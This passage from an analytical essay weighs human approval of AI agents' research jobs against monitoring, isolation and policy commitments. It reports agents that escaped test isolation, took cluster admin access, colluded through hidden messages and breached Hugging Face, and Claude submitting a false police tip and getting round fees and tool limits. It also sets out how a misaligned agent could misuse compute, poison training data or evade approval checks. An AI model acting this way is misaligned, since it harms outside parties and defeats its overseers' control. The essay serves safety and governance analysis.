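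No lab has published how its agents' quotas have changed, so outsiders can't tell whether quotas grow in this way. Scarce chips should slow the growth, because a larger quota for one team leaves less compute for the others, and they will object. They have less reason to object to a higher approval threshold, which lets agents run larger jobs without review but takes no compute from other teams.

A lab can make it harder for quotas to grow by giving every increase an end date. The quota then falls back to its old level unless someone renews the increase each time it expires. This turns part of a standing quota back into a discretionary budget and takes a few hours of a manager's time each year.

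## Incidents and rules that push labs back towards human approval

The economic case for fewer approvals looks strongest while nothing goes badly wrong. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents in which agents did things nobody had authorised. Researchers and governments have also been working on rules to keep people in control of automated research. The incidents and the work on rules have both led labs to add human decisions, but mostly about whole categories of work or very large runs.

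### What an agent could do with unapproved jobs

A misaligned agent is one whose goals differ from those of the people it works for. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two broad ways such an agent could misuse its access to a lab's research. It could use chips meant for experiments for its own work, such as an unauthorised training run or research into evading the lab's monitors. It could also influence how the lab trains later models, for example by slipping unwanted content into their training data or falsifying the results of a safety test.

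An unauthorised training run needs chips, so budgets and caps limit it. In the earlier example, agents that normally used 7,200 GPU-hours a day had a cap of 9,000. The spare 1,800 would keep 75 chips running day and night. That may be enough to adapt an existing model, but the final run in the example funnel used 10 million GPU-hours and would take 15 years at this rate.

An agent that writes or filters training data might need only a few small jobs to tamper with it, and the lab would then use millions of GPU-hours to train a model on the result. An approval threshold based on job size gives no protection against this. Reading each job's code could help, but a reviewer might have to look at the data the job produces to notice anything odd. Having a person check the data when it enters a large run is probably more practical, since a lab has few large runs and a bad dataset does little harm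 until a model is trained on it.

The agents in the 2026 incidents were mostly trying to finish tasks that people had set them, and do not seem to have had hidden plans of this kind.

### The compromise of OpenAI's research infrastructure

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had broken out of the isolated environments where it was testing them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

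The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents that got stuck looked for answers outside the test, and agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages and work together. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks mentioned in those messages.

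Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, one team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the affected service, and OpenAI restarted its tests. By July 8 agents had regained internet access, and on July 11 they entered Hugging Face's systems. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover all this.

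OpenAI responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload individually to decide whether it could safely resume. This is probably the closest thing to per-job approval that a leading lab has publicly described. But a workload is presumably a recurring type of run, so each decision would have covered many later jobs. Even reviewing by workload was slow, and in mid-August a significant number of workloads involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety and alignment research given priority.

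OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold after the pause ended. It describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Stopping all research for two weeks would set a lab back about as much as a 4% slowdown lasting a year. The actual loss could be smaller, because the pause covered only one kind of training on the latest models. It could also be larger, because other work had to move and the largest run stayed on hold.

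Per-job approval would very probably not have prevented the incident. OpenAI had restarted the tests itself, and a reviewer would have seen a standard test of hacking skill, running on a service that staff had just repaired. The agents did the damage during the test, over the following eleven days. A reviewer who knew about the warnings from May might have refused, but that would have required better communication between OpenAI's teams, which more approvals would not have provided. A review of the test's design could also have questioned letting agents work for so long on tasks no model had ever solved, although finding out whether a model can solve them is a large part of the test's purpose.

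Monitoring had a better chance of stopping the agents. OpenAI already used monitors that read models' reasoning, but not on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT would also have helped. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, they made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. These results may somewhat overstate how well the safeguards would have worked at the time, since OpenAI improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour after the incident.

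Isolation mattered most, because agents without internet access could not have entered another company's systems. It failed when the agents combined several previously unknown flaws in a shared service. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, so passing a test does not guarantee that isolation will hold.

A rule that a person must approve each job protects a lab only if agents can't start jobs without that approval. Agents with administrator access to a cluster may be able to bypass the rule or alter the record of who approved what. A lab that relies on approval therefore has to protect the approval system at least as well as it protects the experiments.

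OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rules add a human decision at a point where one could have helped in July, and they require very few reviewers because restarts after a security incident are rare.

Monitoring may not always work better than approval, however. Kahn reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the company's ability to rely on models' written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", and expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. Approving jobs before they start could hardly make up for weaker monitoring, since it would reveal even less of what the agent does. A lab that loses confidence in its monitors would have to depend more on isolation, or run fewer of the jobs it can't supervise.

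### Anthropic's tests on live websites

Anthropic's incidents were less serious, but approval might have had more effect on one of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a fee or an access restriction to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the cybersecurity tests it reported on in July and September.

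*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model came to a page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, made up a tip and submitted it. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The police marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it. Anthropic found out about the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

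Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some public tests offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment. The main drawback is that Anthropic learns less about how models behave on the live web, which is hard to study without letting them use it.

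A careful reviewer could have stopped the test that produced the false tip. The plan let a model act on real websites chosen at random, and a reviewer might have asked why it couldn't use stored copies. With stored copies, the mistake would have been harmless whatever the instructions said. But whoever wrote the list of forbidden actions had evidently thought about the danger and still overlooked web forms, and a second person with ten minutes might have overlooked them too. A reviewer also couldn't have known that the model would come to a page about a murder, because the selection was random.

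In another case, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a researcher's statistics project when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Per-job approval would not have applied, because this was a request to a website rather than a job on Anthropic's cluster. To prevent it, Anthropic would have had to restrict which sites the agent could contact or check each action.

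Anthropic says it has built a tool that blocked all the cases it described. That is encouraging, but a tool built in response to known cases should catch them, and new cases will be a harder test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another tool, which looks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected access to the internet. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This lets agents start thousands of jobs without asking, while people spend time only on the few that the software stops.

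Like OpenAI, Anthropic had people decide when a whole category of work could resume, which is a higher-level decision than approving each job. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved some teams to other work and that each had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous role.

These incidents are good evidence that agents can do serious damage inside jobs that people wanted to run. They don't fairly test everything approval can do, because when a reviewer stops a bad job, there is no incident to report. Also, neither company's incidents involved an agent launching an unauthorised training run, which is the kind of misuse that a person approving jobs would have the best chance of noticing.

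### Proposed rules on human approval

The best-known proposal for a rule came two years before these incidents. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, scientists from several countries, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize, called for a "red line". Clymer and colleagues summarise it as a requirement that people explicitly approve, and assist with, any improvement an AI system makes to itself or to another AI system.

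How much approval this would require depends on what counts as an improvement. If every experiment that might lead to a better model counts, people would have to approve all 1,056 jobs in the example funnel, which would take 176 hours at ten minutes each. They would have to approve only one job if just the final training run counts. OpenAI could probably say that it already meets this second standard, since it reports that people decide whether to scale up. The requirement of human assistance may be harder to meet, because a person who only signed off on research done entirely by agents would be giving very little assistance.

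Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. At their two-day workshop, 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government broadly agreed on four safeguards. The first two apply once agents automate most of a lab's research and engineering. The other two apply once agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, such as the ability to develop new weapons of mass destruction. The right-hand column of the table is an interpretation.

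| Safeguard | What it would mean for jobs |
|---|---|
| Developers thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems and why they consider them safe | People must understand the experiments behind a safety claim, whether or not they approved them in advance |
| Developers can detect agents that seriously misuse compute | Monitors check jobs, and experiments may have compute limits |
| Developers quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks | No direct effect |
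| Developers can prevent people or AI systems from stealing critical software | Strict limits on what any job can reach |

None of the safeguards requires a person to approve each job. The first is in one respect more demanding than approval, because Clymer and colleagues want developers to fully understand the details that matter for safety, and to rely on AI systems to assess the evidence only with a compelling reason to trust them. A reviewer who approves 480 jobs a day would satisfy a rule that requires only a person's approval of each job, but would understand very few of them.

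The second safeguard covers only serious misuse of compute, so agents could still misuse small amounts. This is a reasonable start, since a lab can detect a large unauthorised run much more easily than a small one. But it does little to stop an agent from tampering with training data. For that, Clymer and colleagues separately suggest inspecting the data and overseeing experimental code.

They define a lab as having reached the first threshold if losing its agents would reduce its output more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers, which a lab can roughly check. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have accepted a 40% smaller team in return for three months with agents. That is fairly close to half, though the question was hypothetical and the survey measured preferences, not output. Clymer and colleagues also wrote in April 2025 that most safety practices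 need more than two years of preparation. A lab that started then would not be ready before the spring of 2027, and OpenAI may reach the threshold before then. The thresholds are not binding, and the group intended them as a way to communicate, not as triggers for action.

A more recent set of proposals leaves job approval to the companies. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. In response, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made 23 recommendations. Several would give outsiders more information. Companies would publish data on how far they have automated their research, and Congress would require them to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. A government centre would write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI, and would work with industry on technology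 to verify what companies do with their chips.

Better incident reports could make job approval more useful, because labs currently have to guess how often jobs are harmful. The rate of 1 bad job in 500 used in the earlier examples is invented. If nearly all reported serious incidents came from jobs with internet access, for example, a lab could require approval for those jobs and let agents launch the rest without it.

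IFP would base pacing on thresholds for specific activities. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and chips from the risky research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. OpenAI's August figures suggest that moving chips is feasible. However, most of the chips freed by the restrictions on Astra went to experiments with other models, which suggests that the rule would have to specify where the chips should go.

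### Commitments made in late 2026

Companies made several new commitments and proposals between September and December 2026. Hardly any of them reach single jobs.

| Commitment or proposal | What it controls | Whether it reaches single jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | One very large run | Only that run |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Everything the model could do in that research | All such jobs for 14 days, and none after that |
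| OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | The ability of models | No |
| Six companies agree to have safety teams and outside auditors, with standards for internal controls to follow | How companies supervise themselves | Possibly, depending on the standards |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the first two on November 30. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full paragraph on the delay, which gives the main reasons as protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improving its alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

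The delay may postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This is probably partly because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, so it can start the delayed run with better methods than it would have had in November. A lab can therefore be very strict about its largest run and still lose little research time, as long as its agents can keep running small jobs.

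The 14-day wait, which Amodei describes as an experiment, affects small jobs more directly. If a lab has a new research model every 60 days, and each one makes research 20% faster than the last, waiting 14 days each time would slow research by about 4%. The lab would get two weeks to learn how the new model behaves before relying on the model's experiments. Nobody has to review jobs during the wait, so the delay doesn't grow with the number of agents. But the wait doesn't protect against problems that appear later, and a model that behaves well in two weeks of testing may behave differently with a large compute budget.

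OpenAI made its proposal on the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, want labs to agree on limits that change over time. To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They suggest measuring how well a model predicts text. Such a limit would apply to the resulting model, regardless of how many unapproved jobs went into it. It could still affect approval indirectly if labs had to show that people supervised those jobs as part of the evidence for their safeguards.

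The White House accord is the commitment most likely to affect whether individual jobs need human approval. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could specify which jobs agents may start without approval, or they could only require each company to write its own rules. Even that would be an improvement, since auditors could check whether the company follows them. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that found the standards too burdensome might withdraw.

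### Whether shared rules remove the penalty for slower approval

A lab that requires approval on its own risks falling behind labs that don't. If all labs follow the same rule, none of them gains by dropping it, provided the others can tell when one of them breaks it. In the two-lab game, each lab gained 2 by dropping approval. The rule therefore has to carry an expected penalty of more than 2:

p × F > 2,

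where p is the chance that a violation comes to light and F is the penalty if it does. If half of all violations come to light, F has to exceed 4. If only one in ten does, F has to exceed 20, which is twice the value of each lab's research in the game. Better verification, which IFP recommends, would let governments enforce the rule with much smaller penalties.

If a rule requires only that a person approve each job, a lab can comply with one-minute reviews, and its approval records would look almost the same as those of a lab that reviews carefully. Labs would then compete by reviewing jobs less carefully. Auditors could prevent this by submitting test jobs that are harmless but that reviewers ought to refuse, and requiring each lab to catch a certain share of them. This would be better than a rule requiring human approval, because a lab could meet it with monitors, people or both.

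Reviews would still take time under a shared rule, so the rule should probably exempt small jobs that can do little harm. This fits IFP's criteria, which would limit rules to activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. Waiting for approval delays short experiments proportionally more than long ones, so a lab that relies on many short experiments would have good reason to oppose the rule.

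Companies outside the agreement are also a problem, though perhaps a smaller one than executives fear. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If approval slowed US labs by 5%, they would lose about 18 days a year, and a six-month lead would last ten years, all else being equal. If approval halved their pace, that lead would be gone in a year. An agreement among US companies could therefore survive foreign competition if it covered only some jobs, but probably not if it required a person to approve every small experiment. Lifland thinks reducing AI risk to a very low level would take a slowdown of many years, which would outlast the US lead and so require an agreement with China.

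Some executives hope that good practices can spread without binding rules. Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks people who choose to work at Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that competition can also drive a race to the bottom, and his essay proposes laws on testing, auditing and the speed of AI progress.

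The need to recruit researchers is unlikely to push labs towards approving each job, though. Most of the burden falls on researchers, who spend hours on reviews and whose experiments start late, so a lab that required approval for every small job would probably find it harder to hire them. A rule that covers only dangerous jobs might do better, since few researchers would notice it in their daily work. Besides voluntary slowdowns, Pachocki wants the safety frameworks that labs now adopt by choice to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them.
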